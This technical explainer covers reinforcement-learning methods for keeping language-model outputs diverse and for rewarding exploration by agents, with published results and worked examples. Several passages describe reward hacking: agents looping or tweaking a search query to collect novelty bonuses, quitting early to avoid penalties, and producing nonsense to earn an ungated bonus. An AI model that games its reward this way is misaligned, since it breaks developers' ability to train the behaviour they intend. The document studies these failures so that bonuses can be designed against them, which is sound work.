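Two answers with the same reward have equal exponential factors, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. The two correct answers in the example would stay at 2 to 1, or about 67% and 33%, which is far more balanced than without the penalty. But if one correct answer is 1,000 times as likely as another in the reference model, it is also 1,000 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$.

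When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy strongly favors answers with higher rewards, even if the rewards differ only slightly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used $\beta = 0.001$, at which a reward difference of 0.1 changes the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of $e^{100}$. Even a small bonus for style or format can therefore determine which correct answers the model keeps producing.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the argument by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarding both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, in most cases 1, which the starting model preferred. The theoretical optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, so losing one completely suggests that the training process added to the collapse.

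### Training toward a chosen distribution

If the objective's optimum is the problem, a developer can choose a better optimum and design the reward to match. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks an anchor $z$, the correct response in the batch that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every correct response $y$ the reward

$$R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

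In the example with two correct answers and $\beta = 0.01$, the less common one gets an extra reward of 0.007, which is enough to make both equally likely at the optimum. In the integer task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B trained with one version of MARA produced 4.6 distinct kinds of response on average, compared with 4.0 with GRPO. Its responses also scored higher under a reward model not used in training, but their diversity measured with embeddings was no higher than with GRPO.

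Subtracting the KL penalty from MARA's reward cancels the reference probability of $y$ and leaves $-\beta\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant, so MARA is an entropy term among correct responses. It treats every wording as a separate response, so strange text with a correct answer can earn a large bonus. At $\beta = 0.01$, a correct 1,000-token solution that is 0.1 nats per token less likely than an equally long anchor gets an extra reward of 1, the same as its reward for being correct.

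FlowRL aims to sample responses in proportion to an exponential of their reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, minimize

$$\left(\log Z + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta\hat r\right)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length, $\hat r$ is the reward after GRPO's normalization, and a small network learns $Z$, which makes the target probabilities add up to 1. Here a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's.

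FlowRL's target may not explain these gains. The target includes the reference model, so two correct responses of equal length keep the probability ratio they had under that model. The reward term also dominates the loss. With the published $\beta$ of 15 and two correct rollouts out of eight, the reward term is 26 for a correct rollout, while the probability term is a per-token difference that should usually be below 1. The update is therefore close to an ordinary policy-gradient step with GRPO's advantages.

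*GFlowRL* (2026) replaces the learned network for $Z$ with an estimate from the rollout group, because the network was unstable when trained together with a very large model.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's frequency in its group. Suppose five of eight rollouts give one correct answer, one gives another correct answer, and two are wrong. The common answer's reward becomes 1.6 and the rare one's becomes 8. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are −0.17 and +2.54, so training makes the common answer less likely even though it is correct. If a question has only one correct answer, the normalization cancels the change.

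They tested this method, IPS-GRPO, on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. The scores show the share of valid answers that each trained model found:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks, which is consistent with their updates being similar. The IPS-GRPO result on causal graphs is the best from 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor. Results across these combinations ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, so the method needs tuning.

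### Prompts that no attempt solves

All of these methods depend on finding a correct response. When every rollout in a group fails with a reward of zero, every set of $k$ rollouts fails too, and dividing zero by a frequency leaves it at zero. FlowRL's normalized rewards are also all zero, so only the pull toward the reference model remains.

Max@k can help if failed attempts earn different amounts of partial credit, as in Walder and Karkhanis's coding runs, which rewarded the share of unit tests passed. If the verifier only marks attempts as pass or fail, the developer needs easier prompts, hints or a novelty bonus that differs between failed attempts.

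## Exploration bonuses for agents in multi-step environments

Many language models now work as agents that issue a command, read the result and choose the next command, often for dozens of turns. An exploration bonus for single responses can only be based on comparing texts the model wrote. An agent also acts on an environment, such as a simulated house, a shopping site or a code repository, so a developer can reward it for reaching new states of that environment.

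### Loops, step budgets and token entropy

An agent can return to the same room or web page many times, and a developer can count the visits. This differs from writing a single answer, where the model is never in the same situation twice because the text only gets longer.

An agent often wastes its limited number of steps by returning to states it has already visited. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) show two typical failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One agent repeated an invalid command until it ran out of steps, getting the same failure message each time. Another kept moving between the fridge and the microwave without completing its task.

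Token entropy can miss such loops. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens of reasoning that average 0.6 nats, followed by a 5-token command that averages 0.02. The overall average of 0.55 nats looks healthy, but the environment receives nearly the same command every time. Making the commands more random can cause mistakes. If each step has a 3% chance of a random mistake that ruins the task, only 40% of 30-step episodes avoid one.

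Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, add that high entropy may only mean that the model is unsure, and the action it then samples may reveal nothing new. Telling an agent to explore does not reliably help either. They tested naive exploration, in which the agent tries alternative actions in unfamiliar situations, on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps. It lowered scores in 8 of 12 combinations of training method and model size.

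### What to count, and for how long

A developer who wants to reward new states first has to define a state. The full transcript doesn't work because it never repeats. The exact text of the latest observation works in a simulator that always describes the same situation in the same words, but on a website with a clock, every view would count as new. A coarser definition, such as the agent's location or the page's address, ignores the clock but also misses useful changes, so an agent would earn no bonus for opening a fridge and seeing what is inside.

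The next choice is whether to pay a bonus for new states or charge a penalty for repeated ones. For states, the count-based bonus described earlier becomes $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ includes the current visit to state $s$. Suppose the counts start from zero in each episode and an agent alternates between two states for ten steps. It visits each state five times and earns

$$2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}+\frac{1}{\sqrt4}+\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\right)\approx 6.5$$

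This agent receives a total bonus of 2 when only first visits earn a bonus, and eight penalties under a rule against duplicate observations. The table leaves out the task reward and compares this agent with two that are more useful.

| Behavior | $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus | First-visit bonus | Duplicate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between two states for ten steps | 6.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Visits ten different states | 10 | 10 | 0 |
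| Visits four different states and completes the task | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus, the looping agent receives more exploration reward than the one that completes the task. The first-visit bonus corrects this, but it still rewards an agent for wandering after it could have finished. Potential-based shaping, covered in the next section, can remove that incentive. The penalty is the same for the two useful agents, but it also applies to necessary returns, such as walking back through a hallway. An agent that can end its own episode could also avoid penalties by giving up.

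Counting visits over all of training makes the bonus for repeating a loop much smaller. If the agent had already spent 100 episodes in the same loop, each state would have 500 visits, and another ten steps would earn only about 0.45 from the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus. Lifetime counts therefore give little reward for old loops and direct training toward parts of the environment that the agent has rarely reached. However, the bonus for the same behavior shrinks as training continues, and the agent cannot see the counts that determine it.

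Per-episode counts do not fade in this way. The agent can also work them out from its own history while that history is in its context. They suit a developer who wants the agent to learn a general habit of not repeating steps, which can carry over to environments it has never visited.

### Penalizing repeated observations

Dupty and colleagues use per-episode memory and a penalty. If $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that follows action $t$, the extra reward is

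$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\gamma & \text{if } o_{t+1}\in\{o_1,\dots,o_t\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method compares observations as exact strings, so it needs no embeddings or similarity threshold. The penalty $\gamma$ is 1/40 of the reward for completing the task.

The total penalty also measures how widely the agent explored. If an episode has $L$ observations and $D$ of them are duplicates, the agent has seen $L-D$ different ones, so at a fixed episode length, minimizing the penalty means seeing as many different observations as possible. The episode's visitation entropy, calculated from the share of visits to each observation, is at most $\log(L-D)$. In the two-state loop, $L$ is 10 and $D$ is 8, so visitation entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Ten different observations would give 2.30 nats.

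The rule is also meant to discourage invalid actions, but this works only if every failed action returns the same message and leaves the environment unchanged. The agent can then make one mistake without penalty, but every later failure counts as a duplicate, even if the agent tries a different invalid action. ALFWorld fits because it always returns "Nothing happens." after a failed action. A computer's command line doesn't fit because its error messages vary, so several different mistakes could all avoid the penalty, and a failed command may already have changed some files.

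Dupty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO and the penalty. They also tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The methods GiGPO and ProxMO give agents more detailed credit for individual steps.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 67.1% |
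| PPO with the duplicate penalty | 94.0% | 78.3% |

Only the last row comes from new training runs. The other rows are results from earlier papers, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. When Dupty and colleagues retrained GiGPO and tested both agents on the same 128 ALFWorld episodes, GiGPO succeeded in 89.1% and their agent in 95.3%. The gap was larger in scenes that neither agent had trained on, where GiGPO succeeded in 82.8% of episodes and their agent in 94.5%.

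A more informative experiment trained two PPO agents with the same settings and random seed, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, the results in unfamiliar scenes were:

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Duplicate observations | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
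| Failed actions after the first, per episode | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The order of events supports the idea that less repetition caused the improvement. Around step 50, the penalized agent already repeated fewer observations during training (51.5% against 66.1%), but both agents succeeded in about 21% of episodes, and the difference in success came later. But the comparison has only one run per setting and covers only the first third of the 300 steps used for the main result, so the penalty may partly speed up learning.

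The penalized agent learned to avoid repeating failed actions. It made 10 such repeats in 128 episodes, compared with 19 for GiGPO. It did not become better than GiGPO at recognizing which actions are possible. In familiar scenes, 97.4% of its actions were valid, compared with 98.0% for GiGPO.

With the penalty $\gamma$ at 1/100 of the success reward, results matched those without a penalty, but at 1/10 training became unstable. This may have happened because, at 1/10, an agent that succeeds after more than ten duplicates scores lower than one that fails without any. At 1/40, a successful agent scores lower only after more than 40 duplicates, which is rare in an episode of at most 50 steps.

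Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent cannot cheat the rule because it chooses its actions but not the text of its observations, so it has to reach a different state to avoid the penalty. This is reasonable for ALFWorld, but on a website that displays the search query above the results, changing one word of the query produces a new observation even if the results stay the same.

### Code coverage as a measure of novelty

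For software, a developer can define novelty by the code that runs instead of what appears on the screen. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does this for web apps. Its system, JAMEL, scores a step 1 if the agent's action runs at least one line, branch, statement or function that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. The record of executed code persists when the browser returns to the app's start page, so repeating a familiar sequence of actions scores 0, and the agent has to find longer or less obvious sequences to keep scoring.

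An agent can avoid repeating past behavior only if it has a record of what it has done. Keeping the full history of a long session takes a lot of compute, so JAMEL uses a 2-billion-parameter model to compress each past observation and action into a single vector. A 7-billion-parameter model takes these vectors and the current page as input and outputs the next action.

JAMEL's novelty score could serve as a reward, but Tian and colleagues used it only to select training data for imitation, without reinforcement learning. They had a general-purpose language model explore 86 apps, kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code, and discarded episodes that ran none. They then fine-tuned JAMEL to imitate the remaining 24,000 steps, including some that ran no new code themselves but led to a later step that did. The results therefore do not show what would happen if an agent trained directly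 to maximize the score.

On ten apps outside the training set, each agent had 50 steps per app. The score is the average number of steps that ran new code:

| Agent | Steps with new code |
|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 5.9 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | 19.9 |
| JAMEL | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text and screenshots | 20.9 |

JAMEL matched the Gemini agents with about one eighteenth of the input tokens of the text-only version. It also outperformed the two small agents, but it had trained on exploration in 86 apps from the same collection, while they are general agents for operating software. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the compressed memory from that of the training data.

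Code coverage also does not measure task success. An action that changes a privacy setting can score as much as one that finds a product, and a step that runs one new line scores as much as one that opens a new part of the app. The measure is most useful for software testing, where running more of the code is itself a goal. Tian and colleagues suggest that an agent could first explore an unfamiliar app and then use its memory to carry out a user's instructions, but they did not test this.

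### Rewarding different actions in parallel copies

An agent in a simulator can also explore several copies of the same environment at once. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that can act in up to four copies and sees all the results before its next step. When it needs a candle, for example, it can check three shelves at the same time.

DPEPO scores each step for variety using four terms. Two of them fall when the agent repeats an action, either within one copy or across copies, and the other two fall when it repeats a transition, meaning the same action in the same state. Each term starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor, usually 0.8, with every repetition. The step's score $R$ is half their sum, so it is 2 when nothing repeats. The score then rescales the advantage $A$ that the whole episode receives from the task reward:

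$$A' = \begin{cases} A\,R & \text{if } A>0 \\ A\,(2-R) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A step with no repetition therefore counts double in a successful episode and gets no penalty in a failed one. If the step repeats one earlier action and one earlier transition in the same copy, $R$ is 1.8, and the multiplier is 1.8 in a successful episode and 0.2 in a failed one. The multiplier does not change the sign of the advantage, so the agent never learns to imitate a failed episode because its steps were varied.

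The paper attributes much of the agent's performance to these diversity rewards, but its ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model shows a small effect. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary science experiments.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in a single environment | 77.6% | 77.3% | 35.3% |
| Parallel copies, supervised examples only | 93.6% | 97.8% | 58.9% |
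| Parallel copies, reinforcement learning without diversity rewards | 96.4% | 98.5% | 60.6% |
| Full DPEPO | 98.6% | 97.8% | 61.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the supervised examples and the parallel setup. An episode counts as a success if any of the copies reaches the goal, an advantage that a single-environment agent lacks. The diversity rewards reduced repeated actions and transitions, as intended, but barely changed how often the agent succeeded. The method also needs an environment that a developer can copy, which is easy for a code sandbox and much harder for a robot or a live website.

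### Controlling entropy across turns

Developers can adapt the entropy controls described earlier to multi-turn agents. EPO (Xu et al., 2025) regularizes entropy over whole episodes and smooths it during training. Dupty and colleagues report that EPO addresses failures of exploration and exploitation that cascade when one policy acts over many turns, and that it improved results on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

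Another approach concentrates on what the model writes after a tool returns its output. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that solve mathematics problems with the help of a code interpreter. Their method, TAO-RL, changes the advantage of token $t$ to

$$A'_t = A_t\,(1 + a\,g_t\,z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the average, $a$ sets the strength, and $g_t$ is 1 only for the most uncertain tokens that follow a tool's output. With $a = 0.4$, chosen here for illustration, the multiplier is 1.8 for one of these tokens whose entropy is two standard deviations above average. An advantage of +1.73 becomes +3.11, and one of −0.58 becomes −1.04.

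TAO-RL therefore strengthens both rewards and penalties at uncertain positions, whereas Cheng and colleagues' method weakens penalties there. Neither method directly rewards entropy. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% with TAO-RL and 40.2% with SimpleTIR, an earlier method for training with tools. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the entropy rule, because TAO-RL also discards wrong responses in which every tool call failed, and problems on which all responses are right or all are wrong. Responses were also 18% longer on average, and the code per response grew from 50 to 59 lines, although the accuracy reward did not target either change.

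Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied an agent that answers questions about the three-dimensional layout of a photograph and can zoom in on parts of the image. They compared ordinary training, training with a bonus for correct answers that used the zoom tool, and training with an adaptive entropy term. When entropy was below a target of 0.9 nats, the term's coefficient was 0.03 times the shortfall; otherwise it was zero. A fixed coefficient had again been hard to set.

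The agent used the tool in about 20% of its rollouts at the start, except where Kim and colleagues disabled it.

| Training | Accuracy | Rollouts using the tool at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 2% |
| Tool disabled | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 59.9% | 100% |
| Entropy term | 62.9% | 3% |
| Entropy term, tool disabled | 57.8% | 0% |

The bonus increased the behavior it rewarded, but accuracy hardly improved. Halfway through training, the agent with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often as the ordinary one, but on much the same parts of the image. The average overlap between its chosen regions was 0.557 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.554 under ordinary training and 0.494 with the entropy term.

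Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool acts as scaffolding. Early in training, zooming in on varied regions helps the agent learn to answer from the whole image, and later it no longer needs the tool. The last row of the table supports this, because the entropy term did not help when the tool was unavailable. The 62.9% is the best result during training, so it may be slightly inflated. But the entropy term also scored highest on a medical image test (48.8%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary training) and on a test of depth perception.

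How often an agent takes an action is a poor measure of exploration, because the agent can call a tool in every rollout and keep looking at the same thing.

### The noisy-TV problem

A novelty bonus can fail when the environment contains randomness. In the standard example, a curious agent is in a maze with a television showing static. Every frame is new and unpredictable, so the agent can stay in front of the screen and collect reward forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise that is present anyway from noise that the agent triggers, for example by pressing a button on a remote control. The second kind is especially easy to exploit because the agent can produce it at any time.

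A bonus for surprise mistakenly rewards an agent for uncertainty it can't reduce as well as uncertainty it can. An agent that has never opened a door can learn what is behind it by looking, but it can't learn to predict the next frame of static, however long it watches.

Web and software agents face the same problem in less obvious forms. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that network delays, dynamic page rendering and delayed interface updates make the result of an action partly random. A page may also show a clock, rotating advertisements or a live news feed. A coding agent can print the time, create files with random names or rerun a test that reports its running time.

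Suppose a page displays a clock, an agent refreshes it ten times, and the developer counts exact observations. Each version of the page is new, so the agent earns 10 from either the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus or the first-visit bonus, as much as if it had explored ten different pages. Lifetime counts do not help, because every version still has a count of one. The duplicate rule does not penalize the agent, because no observation repeats, but it does not reward the agent for looping either. This is a strong argument for a penalty in unpredictable environments.

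Rewarding code coverage is another way to limit the problem. A new advertisement usually runs the same code as the last one, and the total reward is finite because the app's own code is finite.

A more general remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the improvement in the agent's predictions. Hou and colleagues train one model to predict the next observation and a second to estimate how large the first model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

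$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\log \text{error before the update}] - \log \text{error now}$$

The reward is 0.69 if the model's prediction error on a new room falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and zero if its error on static stays at 0.8. Hou and colleagues tested this on images of digits, a simulated maze and Atari games, where a model can predict the next image. A language agent would need a model that predicts web pages or command output, and that model's progress may be hard to estimate.

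For many language agents, it is more practical to remove the noise before counting. A developer can delete timestamps, session numbers and advertisements from the observation, or count page addresses instead of full pages. Developers need to choose carefully what to remove, because the task may depend on a changed price or a new message. Before training, they can repeat one short sequence of actions many times and check whether the agent keeps receiving the bonus.

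### Do these agents investigate or only sample?

Learning progress is also central to an argument about whether language agents can be curious at all. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, say that current agents explore stochastically and do not investigate. They define a curious agent by four requirements:

- It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
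- It improves these predictions from what it observes during the episode.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve the predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window.

An agent in an open-ended setting must also choose for itself what to investigate.

One example is an agent that studies a new material. If the agent only samples, it generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

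The argument starts from the fact that a deployed model's weights are fixed. Raising the temperature, drawing more samples or searching over several lines of reasoning changes how the system samples from the model, and retrieved documents or new observations change the model's input. None of them changes the function that turns a context into probabilities. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but usually between episodes, which is too late to guide the next action. Amayuelas and colleagues also object to calling a bonus curiosity-driven if it measures the model's own text, as Dai and colleagues' perplexity bonus does, because it involves no prediction about the environment.

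However, a fixed function can choose actions to gain information. For example, a program can identify a whole number between 1 and 100 with at most seven yes-or-no questions by always asking one that splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Its code never changes, but it chooses each question based on the earlier answers and how much the next answer will narrow the range. A trained policy could do something similar with the observations in its context.

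Amayuelas and colleagues accept part of this reply, namely that a model can make and improve predictions within its context, which would meet the first two requirements. But they object that this alone does not lead the agent to choose actions for the information they provide, or to keep what it learned once the context is full. Whether an agent chooses actions for information depends on what it learned in training, so experiments can settle this for a particular agent. Losing what it learned is a limitation of an agent whose only memory is its context, though such an agent can still investigate within one episode.

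Dupty and colleagues' results give the reply some support. In unfamiliar scenes, 67% of information-gathering actions revealed something new for the agent trained with the penalty, compared with 40% for the agent trained without it. Neither agent's weights changed during these tests, so training had produced a way of searching that carried over to new scenes. But the penalty only discourages repetition, and an agent can learn to avoid repetition without predicting anything.

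Hua and colleagues train more directly for useful information. Their agent writes down an exploration plan and a memory of what it has seen, and a separate model $q$ estimates how well they match those of successful episodes. Leaving out the plan, the reward for a step from state $s$ with memory $m$ to a new state $s'$ is

$$\max\big\{q(m\mid s),\ \gamma^2 q(m+s'\mid s)\big\}$$

where $m+s'$ is the memory with the new state added and $\gamma$, here a discount factor, makes exploration pay only if the new information is worth the delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.57 instead of 0.50. If the existing memory already scores 0.6, the same observation adds nothing. Because the reward depends on success and not on better predictions, an agent could do well by it without meeting Amayuelas and colleagues' definition.

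Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for curiosity in which the developer offers the agent two actions that are equally useful for the task, one of which would reveal more about the environment. The test does not require looking inside the model. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the developer removes the exploration signal. Both actions should lead to observations the agent has not seen before. Otherwise, an agent that has only learned to avoid duplicates could also pass.

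## Attaching a bonus without displacing the task

A developer who has chosen a novelty or diversity bonus still has to combine it with the task reward. This takes some care in GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. As a result, the same bonus can barely affect the update from one group and entirely determine the update from another.

### Before or after normalization

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, with a task reward of 1 each, and receive bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The bonuses have a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.011. If the developer adds them before GRPO computes advantages, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Without the bonuses, all four would be zero, so this group's training signal comes entirely from the bonuses. Reducing the bonus coefficient doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Bonuses one tenth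 as large have a standard deviation one tenth as large, so the advantages are the same.

Now suppose only two of the four are correct, with bonuses of 0.03 and 0, and the wrong ones earn no bonus. The advantages are +1.03, +0.97, −1.00 and −1.00, so the bonus has little effect. The table compares other ways to handle the same two groups.

| Treatment | Four correct | Two correct, two wrong |
|---|---|---|
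| Bonus added before normalization | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | +1.03, +0.97, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Bonus added after normalization | 0, +0.01, +0.02, +0.03 | +1.03, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Added after, but zero if all are correct | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.03, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Added before, all-correct groups discarded | No update | +1.03, +0.97, −1.00, −1.00 |

In ExTra, the method that rewards embedding distance, Hu and colleagues add the bonus after normalization, so the coefficient always equals the extra advantage of a maximally novel correct response. They argue that adding the bonus before normalization can shrink or distort the effect of correctness. This effect is negligible for bonuses of 0.03, but not for large ones. If the two correct responses in the mixed group had bonuses of 1 and 0, adding them before normalization would give advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, and the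 familiar correct response would lose most of its reinforcement. Adding them after normalization would give +2, +1, −1 and −1.

Adding the bonus after normalization has a different weakness, which is that any part of the bonus shared by every response in a group stays in the advantages. Suppose Song and colleagues' count bonus is used with a constant baseline of 0.5, and every response in a group gives a correct answer that training has already seen 100 times. The bonus minus the baseline is then −0.4 for each response. Normalization would have cancelled this shared penalty if the bonus had been added earlier. Since the task advantages are zero, the penalty makes up the whole advantage, so Song and colleagues switch the bonus off in groups that are entirely correct.

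ExTra deliberately keeps its bonus in uniform groups, where every rollout gets the same verifier result, so that the model can still learn varied solutions to easy problems. Discarding these groups loses this benefit and requires more sampling. In the ExTra experiments, DAPO, which replaces uniform groups, needed an average of 3.05 batches of rollouts per training step. If a developer does discard them, the filter needs to use the verifier's results rather than the total reward, because four correct rollouts with slightly different bonuses have different total rewards and would pass a filter on the total.

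### Paying only correct responses

Gating pays the bonus only to rollouts that the verifier accepts:

$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda\, b_i\, \mathbb{1}[\text{response } i \text{ is correct}]$$

where $b_i$ is the bonus and $\lambda$ its coefficient. The evidence for gating is fairly strong. Without it, DIVER's bonus for varied wording and formulas sharply lowered test accuracy in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that an ungated bonus made training unstable because the model could raise its reward with novel nonsense.

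DIVER's bonus has a coefficient of 0.1 and a cap of 0.65, so it adds at most 0.065 to the reward, while a correct answer is worth 1. If the ungated runs used these settings, no wrong response outscored a correct one. A likely cause of the damage in those runs is the groups in which every response was wrong, where even a tiny bonus determines the whole update.

Gating keeps every correct response above every wrong one, but it does not guarantee that a correct response gets a positive advantage. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and the correct responses earn an average bonus of $\bar b$ (after multiplying by the coefficient), a correct response with no bonus falls below the group's mean when

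$$\bar b > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For the bonus to push correct solutions down in a group of eight, its average would have to exceed 3 if two solutions are correct, but 0.14 is enough if seven are. DIVER's maximum bonus of 0.065 is well below the threshold for every mixed group, so it can push correct solutions down only when all eight are correct.

The price of gating is that the bonus disappears on prompts where every attempt fails, which are the prompts most in need of exploration.

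### Capping the bonus

A cap limits how much reward a response can gain from novelty. For their perplexity bonus $B$, Dai and colleagues tie the limit to the task reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\omega_t$ is a weight that changes during training. If, for illustration, $\kappa = 2$ and $\omega_t = 1$, the bonus can raise a wrong response's reward from −1 to at most −0.5, and a correct response's reward from +1 to at most 1.5. Dai and colleagues point out that the bonus cannot turn a penalty into a reward. If the verifier gives wrong answers 0 instead of −1, their cap is zero, so the formula also acts as a gate that allows a bonus only for correct answers.

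This protection applies to the reward, but GRPO trains on advantages. Four wrong responses with rewards of −1 and bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get the same advantages as the four correct ones in the first example, so training reinforces the most surprising mistake with an advantage of +1.34. For PPO, Dai and colleagues instead cap their other bonus, which measures disagreement within the critic, relative to the advantage. Such a cap preserves the advantage's sign and leaves an advantage of zero at zero. It is also safer in GRPO, although it removes any exploration signal from groups whose responses all get the same task reward.

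DIVER's cap is fixed and may bind often. Responses from the trained DIVER model had an average textual diversity of 0.70, so with a cap of 0.65, many of them would gain nothing by differing more. The comparison model, trained with a higher clipping limit and no bonus, had a higher diversity of 0.81 but lower accuracy, so more varied wording can't explain DIVER's advantage. Hu and colleagues did not test the cap separately, but they varied the coefficient and found that accuracy changed little, as one might expect if much of the bonus's effect comes from all-correct groups, where the coefficient cancels.

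### Reducing the bonus during training

Many methods anneal the bonus, starting it strong and weakening it later. Dai and colleagues compared several schedules for the perplexity bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base. One of them, the staircase schedule, keeps the weight high at first and then removes it abruptly.

| Schedule | Average accuracy | Pass@16 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
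| Constant weight | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| Staircase | 50.6% | 48.5% |

With a constant bonus weight, token entropy kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues conclude that exploration should be strong early and that the gentler schedules weaken it too soon. The AIME differences come from only 30 questions, so the ranking of the schedules is less certain than the benefit of eventually removing the bonus.

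Normalization may also explain the staircase's success. Dai and colleagues add the perplexity bonus to the reward before GRPO normalizes it. When all responses in a group earn the same task reward, cutting the bonus's weight to a tenth leaves the advantages the same, so a gradual schedule barely changes the bonus's effect in those groups until the weight reaches zero. Comparing the schedules with the bonus added after normalization would distinguish the two explanations.

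Annealing also has a theoretical justification. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes policy-invariant explicit shaping, a 2022 method by Behboudian and colleagues that steadily reduces an added reward so that the original policy is optimal by the end of training. But the trained model may still differ from one trained without the bonus. If it has learned an odd style that still produces correct answers, the task reward alone does not discourage that style.

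### Potential-based shaping

Gates, caps and schedules limit how far a bonus can distort the objective. Potential-based shaping is meant to leave the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. The developer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this reward preserves the optimal policies. They also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward for moving between states may change which policy is best, apart from simple rescaling of the original reward.

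The reason is that the payments almost cancel over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task with a final state, that term remains, and the agent may be able to influence it.

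The earlier agent earned a bonus for every new place, so it had a reason to keep wandering when it could have finished its task. Let the potential be the number of new places visited so far, with $\gamma = 1$. An agent that visits four places and completes the task collects a bonus of 4, and one that wanders through ten collects 10. If the potential drops to zero when the episode ends, the last step subtracts 4 from the first agent's total and 10 from the second's, so wandering earns nothing overall. If the potential keeps its value at the end, the second agent finishes with 6 more than the first.

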